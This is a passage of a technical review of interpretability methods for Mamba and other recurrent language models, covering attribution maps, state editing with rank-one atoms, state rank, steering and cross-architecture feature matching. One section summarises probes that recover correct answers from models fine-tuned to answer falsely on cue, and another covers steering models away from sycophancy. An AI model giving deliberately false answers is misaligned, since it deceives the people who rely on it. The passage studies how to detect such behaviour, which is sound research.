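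Pitorro and Treviso turn each vector into a score in one of three ways. The simplest score is the vector's length. ALTI measures how much the sum of the output's absolute values falls when the contribution is subtracted. If the output is (3, 1) and a token contributes (2, −1), subtracting it leaves (1, 2), so the total falls from 4 to 3 and the token scores 1 before scaling. A contribution of (−2, 0) would score zero, because subtracting it raises the total to 6. ALTI-Logit traces contributions through all the layers to the model's score for the predicted token. None of the three methods averages raw weights over channels, so opposite effects in different channels don't cancel at this step.

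For the copying task, they trained models with 13 million parameters to repeat a string of 50 tokens and checked whether each map linked a copied token to its source or the source's neighbours. For translation, they fine-tuned pretrained models and compared the maps with reference alignments between source and target words. The table gives average precision on copying and the alignment error for German to English with the 130-million-parameter Mamba.

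| Method | Copying, Mamba (higher is better) | Copying, Mamba-2 (higher is better) | Translation error, Mamba (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden attention | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| Hidden attention with gradients | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.86 |
| MambaLRP | 0.22 | – | 0.50 |
| LaTIM, length | 0.41 | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| LaTIM, ALTI | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| LaTIM, ALTI-Logit | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.68 |

LaTIM improves greatly on hidden attention. Its lead over MambaLRP in translation is less convincing, because the translation figures for LaTIM's length and ALTI scores come from the best single layer, which an analyst can identify only with reference alignments. Among the methods that combine all layers, MambaLRP made fewer errors than ALTI-Logit. Both tests also assume that the model works as a person would expect. A translation model could choose the right word using context that the reference alignment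 doesn't link to that word, and the test would then count a faithful map as wrong.

The approximation error grew with depth in a 370-million-parameter Mamba-2, from an average of 0.21 in the first 16 layers to 0.57 in the last 16. Pitorro and Treviso removed the SiLU before the recurrence and continued training, which made the decomposition exact. The modified model scored 83.3 for translation quality on the COMET scale, slightly below the 83.6 of a model that had the same extra training but kept its SiLU. Both models had an alignment error of 0.46, so making the decomposition exact didn't improve the alignments.

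Pitorro and Treviso also used the maps to study failures. When a text contained several passkeys, the 370-million-parameter model's maps were often not concentrated on the right one. In a task where the models had to identify the three most frequent words, the contributions of repeated words faded over time, which may explain why the models counted badly. They didn't intervene on the models to test that explanation.

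### Tests from late 2026

Newer methods are designed to fix particular weaknesses of these maps. *MambaLIFT* (Kakati and Puhan, 2026) sends relevance through the gates of VMamba, an image classifier, instead of freezing them. Like the method of Liang and colleagues, it explains the difference between two runs and splits joint effects equally. Mamba's write is the product of the step size, write vector and input. If these change from (1, 1, 1) to (2, 1, 3), the product rises from 1 to 6. MambaLIFT attributes 2 of the increase to the step size and 3 to the input, whereas a frozen-gate method would attribute the whole product to the input.

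When Kakati and Puhan tested faithfulness by replacing pixels with the average colour, MambaLIFT was significantly more faithful than MambaLRP on both sizes of VMamba, but it was only about as faithful when they blurred the pixels instead. The shares added up to the total to floating-point precision, but when they intervened on parts of the model, the effects didn't add up in the same way.

Another weakness is the size of these matrices. A causal layer with 384 channels has 192 million hidden attention weights on 1,000 tokens. In *READ*, Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026) point out that a video classifier needs only one row of each matrix, because its prediction comes from a single position. They compute that row during an ordinary forward pass of VideoMamba, with no backward pass, and report faithfulness competitive with methods that need much more computation.

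The row is exact for the state, but the step from the state to the classifier's score is approximate. READ assumes that later blocks pass a contribution on unchanged, but a typical block changes its input vector by 24% of that vector's length, and the first block changes it by 97%. Trędowicz and colleagues reduce the error from the final normalisation by averaging the score's sensitivity over each block's change. They also shift credit back through the convolution to the patches it came from.

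Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, compared models' relevance maps with recordings of where people looked. They produced the relevance maps with Grad-CAM for a convolutional network, a relevance method for a vision transformer and MambaLRP for Vision Mamba. Each cell below gives the overlap between the model's map and the human map (1 means identical), followed by their correlation.

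| Model | Birds | Chest X-rays | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 0.61, 0.74 | 0.55, 0.15 | 0.62, 0.68 |
| Transformer | 0.54, 0.60 | 0.48, 0.16 | 0.54, 0.46 |
| Transformer, mostly frozen in fine-tuning | 0.52, 0.57 | 0.65, −0.04 | 0.44, 0.28 |
| Vision Mamba, mostly frozen in fine-tuning | 0.34, 0.13 | 0.82, −0.01 | 0.36, −0.11 |

Stefani and colleagues interpret the X-ray result to mean that Vision Mamba found the right region but distributed relevance within it differently from the radiologist. This is unlikely because the correlation covers every pixel, and two maps that were high in the same region and low elsewhere would correlate positively. Two maps spread thinly over the whole image would produce high overlap without correlation. The frozen transformer shows a milder version of the same pattern, so the training procedure may be partly responsible. Vision Mamba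 also classified only 63.6% of the X-rays correctly, compared with 81.3% for the fully trained transformer.

The method may also have hurt Vision Mamba's results. Stefani and colleagues discard negative relevance, and at the output gate their formula sends all relevance to the recurrence instead of splitting it evenly. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues had tested one-sided rules like this and found them less faithful. A map can also resemble human gaze without being faithful, and Stefani and colleagues don't claim that a more human-like map makes a model better.

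### How this compares with a transformer

A softmax head computes a single matrix of positive weights in normal operation. An analyst of a recurrent layer has to reconstruct the matrix, decide how to treat negative entries, and, in the original Mamba, condense hundreds of channels into a readable form. For Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet, the reconstructed matrix is about as easy to work with as a transformer's.

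A transformer's attention weights are themselves a weak basis for explanation. *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), which Wolf and colleagues cite, makes this objection, and it applies equally to hidden attention. Above the first layer, each position already contains information from many tokens, so a large weight on the position of "Paris" doesn't mean that the word mattered. The attention matrix also has the limits of any frozen-gate analysis.

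Transformers have methods closely related to the better ones for Mamba. Rollout and ALTI came from transformer research, and relevance propagation for transformers makes the same compromise as MambaLRP. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) describes a version that holds the attention weights constant, and notes that letting gradients pass through the queries and keys breaks conservation. The findings are comparable too. In biographies of nurses, gendered words made up 5.8% of the most relevant tokens for a 130-million-parameter Mamba, while an earlier study found 6% for the transformer RoBERTa and 24% for GPT-2.

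Hidden attention therefore gives researchers the same kind of information as a transformer's attention weights, except that it also shows forgetting as a separate factor in heads with a single decay gate. The table is more useful for planning interventions, because researchers can delete chosen weights and measure the effect, as they have done to trace how Mamba recalls facts.

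## Decomposing and editing what is written to the state

Hidden attention matrices describe what later tokens receive from the state. Researchers can also edit the state itself and let the model continue. In a head with a matrix state, such as one in Gated DeltaNet, each token writes βkvᵀ, a matrix built from a key k and a value v. Every row is a multiple of v, so the matrix has rank one. If keys and values have 128 numbers each, a write changes up to 16,384 entries of the state, but 256 numbers are enough to describe it. An analyst can therefore remove a single write, or replace it with another rank-one matrix, and calculate how the change propagates.

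### How a change to the state travels

Suppose someone adds a small matrix ε abᵀ to the state of one Gated DeltaNet head after token s. The vector a plays the role of a key, b plays the role of a value, and ε sets the size. Let Dₜ be the difference between the changed state and the original one at a later token t of the same text. Both states receive the same later writes, which cancel when we subtract, so

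Dₜ = αₜ(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ)Dₜ₋₁.

An edit to a layer's state leaves that layer's gates and keys unchanged, because the layer computes them from its input and the edit changes only its output. A frozen-gate analysis of a changed input, by contrast, has to assume that the gates stay fixed. Once the edited model generates different tokens, its gates and keys no longer match those of the unedited run, and the layers above respond to the edit nonlinearly.

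Each step multiplies the difference from the left, so b never changes and the difference keeps its rank of one:

Dₜ = ε aₜbᵀ, with aₜ = αₜ(aₜ₋₁ − βₜ(kₜ·aₜ₋₁)kₜ) and aₛ = a.

A later query reads Dₜᵀqₜ = ε(aₜ·qₜ)b, so the edit adds b to the head's output in proportion to how well the query matches what is left of a.

A shorter formula drops the erase term and replaces aₜ with (αₜ ⋯ αₛ₊₁)a. This is exact for Mamba-2, which has no erase term, but in Gated DeltaNet it is accurate only if the later keys are nearly perpendicular to a. For example, if a = (1, 0) and one later token has α = 0.9, β = 0.5 and the key (0.8, 0.6), the shorter formula gives (0.9, 0), while the full one gives (0.612, −0.216).

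| Query | Amount of b read, short formula | Amount of b read, with erase term |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), same as a | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| (0.8, 0.6), same as the later key | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| (0, 1), at right angles to a | 0 | −0.22 |

Small overlaps add up. If the later keys pointed in random directions in 128 dimensions and every β were 0.5, the erase term would remove about a third of a's strength over 100 tokens on average, on top of the decay. As *Gated DeltaNet-2* points out, Gated DeltaNet uses β to control both erasing and writing, so a token that writes strongly also erases more of an earlier edit.

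A softmax layer needs no such calculation, because each key and value stays unchanged in the cache. If an analyst changes token i's cached value by δ, the layer's output at token t changes by exactly pₜᵢδ. But changing a cached key alters every weight, and inserting an extra key-value pair takes weight away from all the others. A pair inserted into a matrix state adds its own contribution without changing the others, so the effects of several edits to one head's state add up in its output. However, the state mixes the tokens together, so the analyst first has to find out what it contains.

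### Atoms in the shape of a write

The features of an ordinary sparse autoencoder are vectors, so none of them can stand in for a write. Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, instead trained one whose features, called atoms, are rank-one matrices. The method works as follows:

1. Run the small hybrid Qwen3.5-0.8B on 5,000 web passages of 1,024 tokens each, and record the states of individual heads in layers 1, 9 and 17.
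2. For each head, subtract the average state and train an autoencoder with 2,048 atoms to rebuild the remainder, using at most 32 atoms for any one state.
3. At a token where atoms are active, pick the one with the largest coefficient.
4. Remove the token's write βkvᵀ, insert the atom multiplied by its coefficient, and continue the forward pass.
5. Compare the model's final next-token probabilities with the original ones, using the KL divergence, which is zero if the two distributions are identical.
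6. Repeat the comparison with the write deleted, and again with a random atom at the same coefficient.

The autoencoder learns to reconstruct states, but the test replaces writes, so training does not force an atom to resemble a single write. In head 4 of layer 9, which Young studied most closely, only 316 of the 2,048 atoms were active on held-out text. One active atom responds to punctuation next to list numbers, and another to pieces of newly introduced names.

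The table gives the median KL divergence for head 4 of each Qwen layer and for one head of Mamba-2-370M.

| Layer | Positions | Atom | Write deleted | Random atom | Atom closer than deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, layer 1 | 1,500 | 2.07 | 2.82 | 3.58 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, layer 9 | 1,851 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 2.02 | 91.2% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, layer 17 | 1,500 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.43 | 92.3% |
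| Mamba-2-370M, layer 24 | 2,500 | 0.97 | 1.62 | 2.32 | 88.1% |

At 92.4% of the 4,851 Qwen positions, the atom came closer to the original output than deletion did. The 15 heads of layer 9 with active atoms averaged 89.3%, so the result doesn't depend on a lucky choice of head.

An atom can be a poor copy of a write even when substituting it does less damage than deleting the write. Going by the medians, substitution avoids about two thirds of the damage from deletion in layer 9, but less than a third in layers 1 and 17. In another test in layer 9, the model's top prediction changed at about 40% of positions with a typical atom, compared with 63% to 70% after deletion.

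Deletion is also an unusually harsh control in Gated DeltaNet. Before writing its new value, the token erases part of what the state held under its key, and Young's deletion removes the new value without restoring the old one. If β is one, a query equal to that key then returns zero. Cancelling the token's whole update, which also has rank one, would be a fairer comparison.

Deleting the writes at every position where one large group of layer-9 atoms was active raised the model's loss by only 0.005 bits per token over 20 passages. That is hard to reconcile with a median change of 1.09 from deleting a single write in the same head.

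The rank-one shape of the atoms seems to matter less than the idea behind WriteSAE suggests. As a baseline, Young trained an ordinary autoencoder on the flattened state and kept only the strongest rank-one part of each reconstruction. This baseline did as well as the rank-one atoms in Gated DeltaNet (91.4% against 91.3%), and both methods did slightly worse than chance in RWKV-7. The rank-one atoms helped only in Mamba-2, with 82.9% against 76.3% in an earlier run.

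### A formula for the effect on a prediction

Young also predicts how much an edit changes the model's score (logit) for a given token. If the edit adds a small multiple of the atom vwᵀ, the formula is

change in score ≈ G × (w·q) × (v·u),

where G is the product of the later decay gates, q is the query that reads the state, and u is the token's vector in the model's output layer.

*WriteSAE* mixes two layouts of the state, which affects the order of the two factors. It writes the state update with the key first, as kvᵀ, so the dot product with the query should use an atom's first vector, giving (v·q)(w·u). The appendix gets the published order by reading the state as Sq, which is right if the value comes first, as in vkᵀ. But then the transition has to multiply the state from the right, and the appendix multiplies from the left. Nazari and Rusch (2026), in *On State Reduction in Linear Attention*,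 use the value-first layout consistently, and Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *State Rank Dynamics in Linear Attention LLMs*, use the key-first one. The mismatch may be only a slip in notation, but both vectors have 128 entries, so code that swapped them would run without an error. The formula also leaves out the head's output matrix, which is needed to convert between the 128-number value and the longer vector u.

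The formula fit the measured changes with a median R² of 0.98 across eight atoms, and a larger check with 50 atoms gave the same median. Young describes the formula as having no fitted parameters, but the appendix estimates G by least squares, separately for each combination of prompt, atom and token. G therefore also absorbs the erase term and everything that later layers do to the signal. The 0.98 shows that the formula can describe the changes after fitting, which is easier than predicting them in advance. This figure also applies only to the tokens that the edit affects most. For the token ranked 50th, R² was about 0.05.

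### Edits to the state

A better test of the formula is to use it to choose an edit. Young computed the value direction that should raise a target token's score most and wrote it to the state at a single position. The score moved in the predicted direction in 84.6% of 2,000 trials, but the formula barely predicted the size of the change. The correlation between predicted and measured changes was 0.16, and the pooled R² was −0.06, slightly worse than guessing the average change every time.

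Stronger edits changed the text the model generated. Young applied the chosen direction at three consecutive positions, at three times the size of the model's own write, and let the model generate 20 tokens. For targets that the unedited model had ranked between 100th and 1,000th, the share of continuations containing the target rose from 33.3% to 100% across 300 trials. At half the edit strength, the share was 66.7%. Rates of exactly one third, two thirds and all suggest that the trials succeeded or failed in large groups, so there were probably fewer than 300 independent trials. Young reports a comparison with the unedited model, but not with a random write of the same size.

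Three other groups of targets began much further down the ranking and never appeared in the text, although they moved up by thousands of places. Doubling the edit's strength again made the overall result worse.

Young also removed one atom's contribution at 150 positions where it was active. This lowered the log-probability of the token the atom promoted by a median of 0.116. But Young had chosen that token because its log-probability fell the most, and it ranked around 68,000th before the removal, so the model would not have produced it anyway. Adding the atom at 150 other positions had no significant effect.

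In Qwen3.5-4B, a larger model, Young amplified atoms that were more active at sentence boundaries. The average number of line breaks in 400 tokens fell from 16.8 to 11.2, while amplifying random atoms at twice that dose raised it to 19.0. The experiment shows that the atoms affect the text, but not what they represent, because there is no obvious reason why boosting sentence-boundary atoms should reduce line breaks. A similar experiment with proper-noun atoms in another layer had no effect.

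Young calls the generation experiment the first to steer a recurrent layer through its cache, but Paulo, Marshall and Belrose had steered Mamba and RWKV models through their compressed state in 2024.

*WriteSAE* also reports several failures. The formula had negative R² on Mamba-2 and in one layer of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the generation edit had no effect in 3,600 trials on Mamba-2. In the same Qwen layer, atoms beat deletion at 48% of 600 positions, no better than chance, even though that layer's autoencoder reconstructed states more accurately than the small model's did. Accurate reconstruction of the state evidently doesn't guarantee that the atoms match individual writes.

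The atoms also change between training runs. When Young retrained the autoencoder with different random seeds, fewer than 1% of the atoms reappeared, so a label such as "the proper-noun atom" describes an atom from one particular run.

### Do gates blur the writes?

Young used cosine similarity, which is 1 for a perfect match, to measure how closely the atoms line up with the model's own writes. The highest figure, 0.997, came from a DeltaNet model without a decay gate. The gated Qwen3.5 models scored between 0.085 and 0.262. Taken alone, these figures suggest that gates hide the structure of individual writes. The table adds the other DeltaNet results and some differences in set-up. Its last two columns cover only the atoms that Young classed as aligned with writes.

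| Model | Decay gate | Layer | Atoms allowed per state | Aligned atoms | Median cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet 1.3B | no | 12 | 32 | 0 | – |
| DeltaNet 1.3B | no | 12 | 64 | 2 | 0.218 |
| DeltaNet 1.3B | no | 12 | 128 | 6 | 0.997 |
| DeltaNet 1.3B | no | 6 | 64 | 4 | 0.524 |
| DeltaNet 1.3B | no | 18 | 64 | 21 | 0.209 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | yes | 9 | 32 | 222 | 0.262 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | yes | 12 | 32 | 220 | 0.152 |
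| Qwen3.5-27B | yes | 32 | 32 | 147 | 0.085 |

The 0.997 for DeltaNet comes from six atoms and an autoencoder that could use four times as many atoms per state as those for Qwen. When the autoencoder could use only half as many, the same DeltaNet head scored below the smallest gated model. DeltaNet is also purely recurrent and was trained differently, whereas the Qwen models are hybrids. All three Qwen models have gates, so gating can't explain why the cosine falls by two thirds between the smallest and the largest. Model size, layer and head all differ across these models.

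A high cosine doesn't make an atom a good replacement, either. In the DeltaNet head with the 0.997 score, atoms beat deletion at 48.3% of positions, which is again no better than chance. One direction accounted for 98% of that head's state, and Young suggests that the atoms had learned this accumulated average rather than the latest write. With a decay gate, old content fades, so the latest write makes up more of the state. The gated model did better than the ungated one on the causal test, but the comparison is inconclusive because it covers only two heads from two very different models.

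Young attributes the differences between architectures to the rank of the write, but this can't be the reason, because Mamba-2, gated linear attention and Gated DeltaNet all add a rank-one matrix βkvᵀ per token. The first two differ from Gated DeltaNet in their transitions. *WriteSAE* classes them as models with diagonal writes, and their cosines are low, at 0.058 and 0.110.

### How much of the state a model uses

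The near rank-one DeltaNet state is an extreme case of a common pattern, in which a state responds much more strongly to queries in some directions than in others. The state's singular values measure the strength of these responses. Nazari and Rusch summarize them with the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest. For a 128-by-128 state, the stable rank is 128 if the state responds equally in all directions and close to one if a single direction dominates. In trained DeltaNet models, it was far below the maximum.

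A lopsided state is sensitive to errors in the query. Suppose it responds ten times as strongly to queries in one direction as in another. If a query points along the weak direction but has a 1% error towards the strong one, the output has a 10% error. Information in the weak directions may therefore be present but hard for the model to read.

Nazari and Rusch removed half the key channels from a Gated DeltaNet with 1.3 billion parameters, then trained it briefly to recover. Its average accuracy on standard tasks fell only from 59.4% to 58.0%. Removing channels at random gave 57.8%, so the choice of channels hardly affected this average. Accuracy at finding a fact hidden in 4,000 tokens fell far more, from 81.3% to 61.9%. The hybrid Qwen3.5-9B's retrieval accuracy stayed at 100% after it lost half of its recurrent state, possibly because its attention layers do the retrieving.

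Sun and colleagues found that the recurrent heads in Qwen3-Next, another hybrid, fall into two groups. The rank of the state climbs to nearly the maximum of 128 in one group and stays low in the other. Each head stayed in its group throughout a text and across prose, code and mathematics, although artificially repetitive input lowered the ranks. The researchers then removed each group in turn and measured accuracy in per cent.

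| Qwen3-Next version | Heads removed | MATH-500 | GSM8K (school mathematics) | Hidden-fact retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | none | 75.0 | 100.0 | 93.8 |
| Instruct | high-rank | 68.8 | 96.9 | 90.6 |
| Instruct | low-rank | 25.0 | 75.0 | 46.9 |
| Thinking | none | 78.1 | 96.9 | 90.6 |
| Thinking | high-rank | 65.6 | 90.6 | 62.5 |
| Thinking | low-rank | 25.0 | 75.0 | 43.8 |

The low-rank heads clearly matter more, which is surprising if one thinks of rank as the amount of information stored. Sun and colleagues suggest that high-rank heads store everything indiscriminately, while low-rank heads store a few selected items with little interference. They call the high-rank heads redundant, but removing them lowered the Thinking model's retrieval score by 28 points. Every score in the table is a multiple of 1/32, so each test may have had only 32 questions, in which case the drop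 from 93.8% to 90.6% is a difference of one question.

The two studies define rank differently. Sun and colleagues count every singular value larger than one ten-thousandth of the largest. A state with one singular value of 10 and 127 values of 1 has a rank of 128 by their count but a stable rank of 2.3. The same head could therefore be high-rank in one study and low-rank in the other.

Neither measure identifies the facts in a state. Both are easy to compute because the state is a matrix, but an analyst could also compute them for a softmax head by stacking its cached keys or values into a matrix.

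### What text the state still contains

A more direct approach is to try to reconstruct the text from the state. In *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025) ran a frozen Mamba model on a passage and passed the model's final state, including the short convolution's cache, to a second Mamba model. They trained the second model to reproduce the passage, separately for each length from 4 to 256 tokens. Unlike sparse autoencoders, these autoencoders don't produce a list of features.

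With the smallest Mamba (130 million parameters), the overlap between the original and the reconstruction was 98.6% for 4 tokens, 85.0% for 128 and 66.6% for 256. In news text, its reconstructions left out 50.8% of numbers and 35.8% of the tokens in names of organisations, compared with 22.7% and 12.3% for a model with 1.4 billion parameters. At 256 tokens, the smallest model's overlap was 41.6% for mathematics problems and 69.7% for web text. For tweets in African American Vernacular English it was 59.7%, compared with 65.3% for versions of the same tweets in Standard American English. When the input was one token repeated many times, the decoder usually recovered the token but not the number of repetitions.

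Hossain and colleagues link the losses to rarity. In a sample of the training data, each distinct number occurred 14 times on average, while each distinct determiner (words such as "the") occurred about 16,000 times. This is only a correlation, and determiners are also easier to guess from context, since a decoder that has learned English can fill in a missing "the" without information from the state.

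The size of the state can't explain the omissions at these lengths, because even the smallest Mamba's state has about 590,000 numbers, far more than 256 tokens require. Either the model never learned to keep the details, or it kept them in a form that the decoder couldn't read. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that decoder errors could account for some of the omissions, so their figures are best read as a lower limit on what the state contains. Like a linear probe, the decoder may also recover information that the model never uses.

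### Why early and late items survive

An item's position also affects whether it survives in the state. Hossain and colleagues report that their reconstructions omitted the earliest tokens up to six times as often as the latest, although a caption in the same paper describes the opposite. One would expect a decaying state to forget early tokens. Das and Zhu, in *Understanding and Fixing Bottlenecks in State Space Models*, trace this recency bias to decay values that collapse into a narrow range during training. Their remedy is to fix one state dimension so that it never forgets and another so that it forgets immediately.

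Other experiments found that a model can also recall early items well. *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* gave Falcon-Mamba 7B lists of 8 to 128 short facts such as "Mike likes Sara" and then asked for one of them. Recall was best for the first and last facts and worst for those in the middle.

To find out where the first fact was stored, the researchers multiplied each channel's decay factors from the second token to the end of the list. This search took little compute because the unrolled recurrence let them pick out candidate channels using the decay factors from one forward pass. Channels in which most state entries kept at least 70% of an early write were concentrated in a few layers, especially layer 17. In the three layers with the most such channels, the researchers then set those channels' transitions to zero during the first fact. Recall of that fact dropped sharply,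 while zeroing the transitions of the same number of random channels had little effect.

Two other results are less clear. Random tokens between the list and the question lowered recall, especially for the latest facts, which is consistent with a short-term memory that later input overwrites. Recall of the middle facts was worse when every fact used the same verb. The paper attributes this to faster forgetting, but the smaller step sizes it measured when the verb was repeated suggest weaker writes to the state instead.

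Fixed recurrences can also favour early items. *Emergence of the Primacy Effect in Structured State-Space Models* trained models on an artificial memory task and found that they mostly retained the items presented first. Even when every mode decays, an older item can have a stronger effect than a recent one, because a read-out can subtract one mode from another. For example, with eigenvalues of 0.99 and 0.9 and read-out weights of 1 and −1, the response to an input is 0.09 after one token, 0.56 after ten and 0.71 after 25, and then it fades.

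Transformers show these position effects too. In *Beyond Semantics*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues tested four transformers and three recurrent or state space models on prompts with a repeated token, shuffling the rest of the context hundreds of times to remove the influence of its content. Both kinds of model favoured tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the repeated token, and the strength of this effect depended on position in ways that varied between models.

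## Features and steering methods carried over from transformers

An analyst can also study a recurrent model without examining or changing its state. Many tools for transformers read or change only the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its result, and Mamba and RWKV models have one too. These tools should run on a recurrent model without modification, but they won't necessarily work better there. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2025; preprint 2024) tested three of them in *Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?*

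### Steering through the residual stream and the state

Contrastive activation addition pushes a model towards or away from a behaviour such as sycophancy:

1. Collect multiple-choice questions in which one answer shows the behaviour and the other doesn't.
2. Average the residual stream at the answer letter over the prompts that show the behaviour, and subtract the average over the prompts that don't. The difference is the steering vector.
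3. Add a multiple of this vector to the residual stream of one layer while the model runs. A negative multiple should make the behaviour less likely.

Paulo and colleagues tried this on seven behaviours. They compared Mamba (2.8 billion parameters) with BTLM, a 3-billion-parameter transformer trained on the same data. They also compared the 7-billion-parameter versions of RWKV-5 and Llama 2. For many behaviours the recurrent models responded less than the transformers, although the researchers had expected their compressed state to make them easier to steer. The largest change in the probability of any behaviour was 0.15 in Mamba and 0.20 in BTLM. RWKV-5 also responded less than Llama 2, though more predictably, since Llama 2's response didn't always grow with the multiplier. These comparisons are rough, because activations differ in size between models and the researchers reported results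 for the most responsive layer of each.

The same averaging also produces a steering vector for the state, which in Mamba includes the convolution's cache. Steering both the state and the residual stream had a slightly larger effect than steering the residual stream alone, but the effect was smaller than the sum of the two separate effects. For one behaviour in Mamba, adding the state vector slightly weakened the response. Paulo and colleagues suggest that changing the residual stream already changes the state, because the layer uses that stream to compute what it writes to the state.

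A recurrent model's state needs to be edited only once to steer a response. Paulo and colleagues computed the difference between RWKV-5's states for "Use French" and "Write in English", added half of it to the state at the last token before the response, and got a French story about dogs. They give examples like this one but no success rates. Edits to a transformer's cache also persist, so steering with a single edit isn't unique to recurrent models.

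### Intermediate predictions and suppressed answers

The tuned lens shows what a model would predict if it stopped at an intermediate layer. An older method, the logit lens, applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix directly to the residual vector h of that layer. The tuned lens first transforms h into Ah + b, where A and b are trained for each layer to bring its prediction close to the model's final one.

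On three Mamba models and an RWKV-4 model, the tuned lens predicted better than the logit lens at every layer, and its predictions improved steadily with depth, as in transformers. In Mamba's earliest layers, the lenses return the input token rather than a prediction of the next one. Paulo and colleagues attribute this to Mamba's use of one matrix for both input and output tokens, a design choice unrelated to recurrence.

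Their last test concerned models that give false answers. They fine-tuned Mamba and BTLM on eleven tasks to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned "Alice" and wrongly when it mentioned "Bob". They then trained linear probes on easy Alice questions and checked whether the probes could recover the correct answers to hard Bob questions. They scored the probes by AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

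With six probing methods, Mamba scored between 0.71 and 0.78 and BTLM between 0.52 and 0.75. Mamba scored higher with every method, but much of its lead comes from one large gap (0.76 against 0.52), and the other five gaps average 0.04. A second test used the probes' outputs from all layers to detect Bob prompts, and BTLM scored higher with every method, again by about 0.04. The results don't favour either architecture, because they cover only one model of each kind and the differences are mostly small and in opposite directions.

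### Do Mamba and Pythia learn the same features?

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) directly compared the features of Mamba-130M with those of Pythia-160M, a transformer. They trained sparse autoencoders with 24,576 features each on the residual stream after every layer of both models. They then ran the models on the same million tokens and matched each Pythia feature with the Mamba feature, from any layer, whose activations correlated most strongly with its own.

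The best of many correlations can be high by chance, so Wang and colleagues repeated the search with three baselines: random features of equal number and sparsity, a second Pythia model from a different training run, and a second set of autoencoders for the same Pythia model. The table gives the average best correlation.

| Pythia's features compared with | Small models | 2.8-billion-parameter models |
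|---|---|---|
| A second set of autoencoders for the same Pythia | 0.806 | 0.878 |
| Another Pythia | 0.725 | 0.847 |
| Mamba | 0.681 | 0.792 |
| Random features | below 0.2 | – |

Replacing Pythia with Mamba therefore costs only 0.04 to 0.06 more than replacing it with another Pythia. The true cost may be a little higher, since the small Mamba has twice as many layers and so offers twice as many candidates for a match. (The 2024 preprint of *Towards Universality* gives higher averages for the small models, such as 0.74 for Mamba, because it used a different collection of text.)

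Many of the close matches are weak evidence of how either model handles context. Pairs with a correlation near one mostly respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark or a word prefix. The residual stream contains the current token before any mixer has run, so a feature for the token "in" could look the same whether attention or a recurrence follows. Features with more complex meanings usually correlated at 0.3 to 0.8, and those below about 0.2 mostly had no clear meaning. GPT-4o rated the features for complexity and consistency, but its ratings explained only 29% of the variation in human experts' complexity scores and 17% in their consistency scores.

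Recurrent models' features also didn't always match each other better than they matched a transformer's. Mamba's features had an average best correlation of 0.74 with those of Pythia, a transformer, and 0.71 with those of a small RWKV model, which is recurrent like Mamba. RWKV's features matched less well, averaging 0.55 with Mamba's and 0.49 with Pythia's.

Wang and colleagues couldn't identify any feature that belongs to only one architecture, because a low correlation can mean either a different concept or the same complex concept with different strengths. They warn that a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once, can represent one shared concept as two different ones. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) reports the opposite problem when comparing two kinds of language model. Its crosscoder classed many features as shared although their directions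 barely matched. The number of shared features found therefore depends heavily on the method.

### Induction, one position late

Wang and colleagues also looked for the induction circuit in Mamba-130M. Given a random sequence of the form A B … A, the model should predict B. They ran the model on a second sequence with one token changed, copied selected internal values from that run into the original run, and measured how much the score for B fell.

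Transplanting the state of layer 17 just before the second A lowered the score by 8 to 10 points, whether the two As were 8 or 128 tokens apart. No other layer's state lowered it by much more than 2 points. The researchers then traced where layer 17 got its information. The table gives the change in the score for B across five distances.

| Transplanted in layer 17 | At A | At B | At the token after B |
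|---|---|---|---|
| Input to the recurrence, from a run with a different B | 0 | about 0 | −9.1 to −16.8 |
| Input to the convolution, from a run with a different B | 0 | −9.1 to −15.2 | −0.1 to 0.3 |
| Input to the convolution, from a run with a different A | −8.3 to −11.4 | −1.5 to 0.7 | 0 to 0.2 |

The short convolution covers the current token and the three before it. At the token after B, it combines A and B, and the recurrence writes the pair to the state. The model can then retrieve B from the state at the second A. A transformer usually needs two attention heads in different layers to do this. The first copies information about A to B's position, and the second attends to that position when A appears again.

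The convolution could also have combined A and B at B's own position, but replacing the recurrence's input there had no effect. Wang and colleagues call this delay the "off-by-one" pattern. They also saw it in an early look at a task about names, but don't know why it arises.

This pattern can mislead anyone who analyses the recurrence alone. A hidden attention matrix computed without the convolution would link the prediction to the token after B, which may have nothing to do with the answer, and an analyst who deleted the write at B would wrongly conclude that B was irrelevant. *Achilles' Heel of Mamba* (2025) notes more generally that the recurrence receives only tokens that a nonlinear convolution has already mixed. The main structural difference that Wang and colleagues found between the two induction circuits therefore comes from a nonlinear part of the block.

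### A claim of 99.98% alignment

Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues report much closer agreement between the architectures in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (September 2026). They recorded which features in the middle layers of Mamba-130M and Pythia-70M were active at each of 10 million Wikipedia tokens. They scored each pair of features, one from each model, by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tokens on which both are active divided by the number on which at least one is. They class a Mamba feature as aligned if its best match scores above 0.35, and 12,285 of the 12,288 Mamba features do.

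All the best matches score between 0.234 and 0.411. If two features are each active on 1,000 tokens and score 0.35, they share only 519 of those tokens, and even at 0.411 they share 583. These scores don't support calling the two models' features "virtually identical".

The score also means little without a chance baseline. Two unrelated features would score about 0.005 if each were active on 1% of tokens, but about 0.33 if each were active on half of them. Nagaraj and colleagues count any activation above zero and don't report how often the features are active. They chose the threshold after seeing the distribution and leave the chance baseline to future work.

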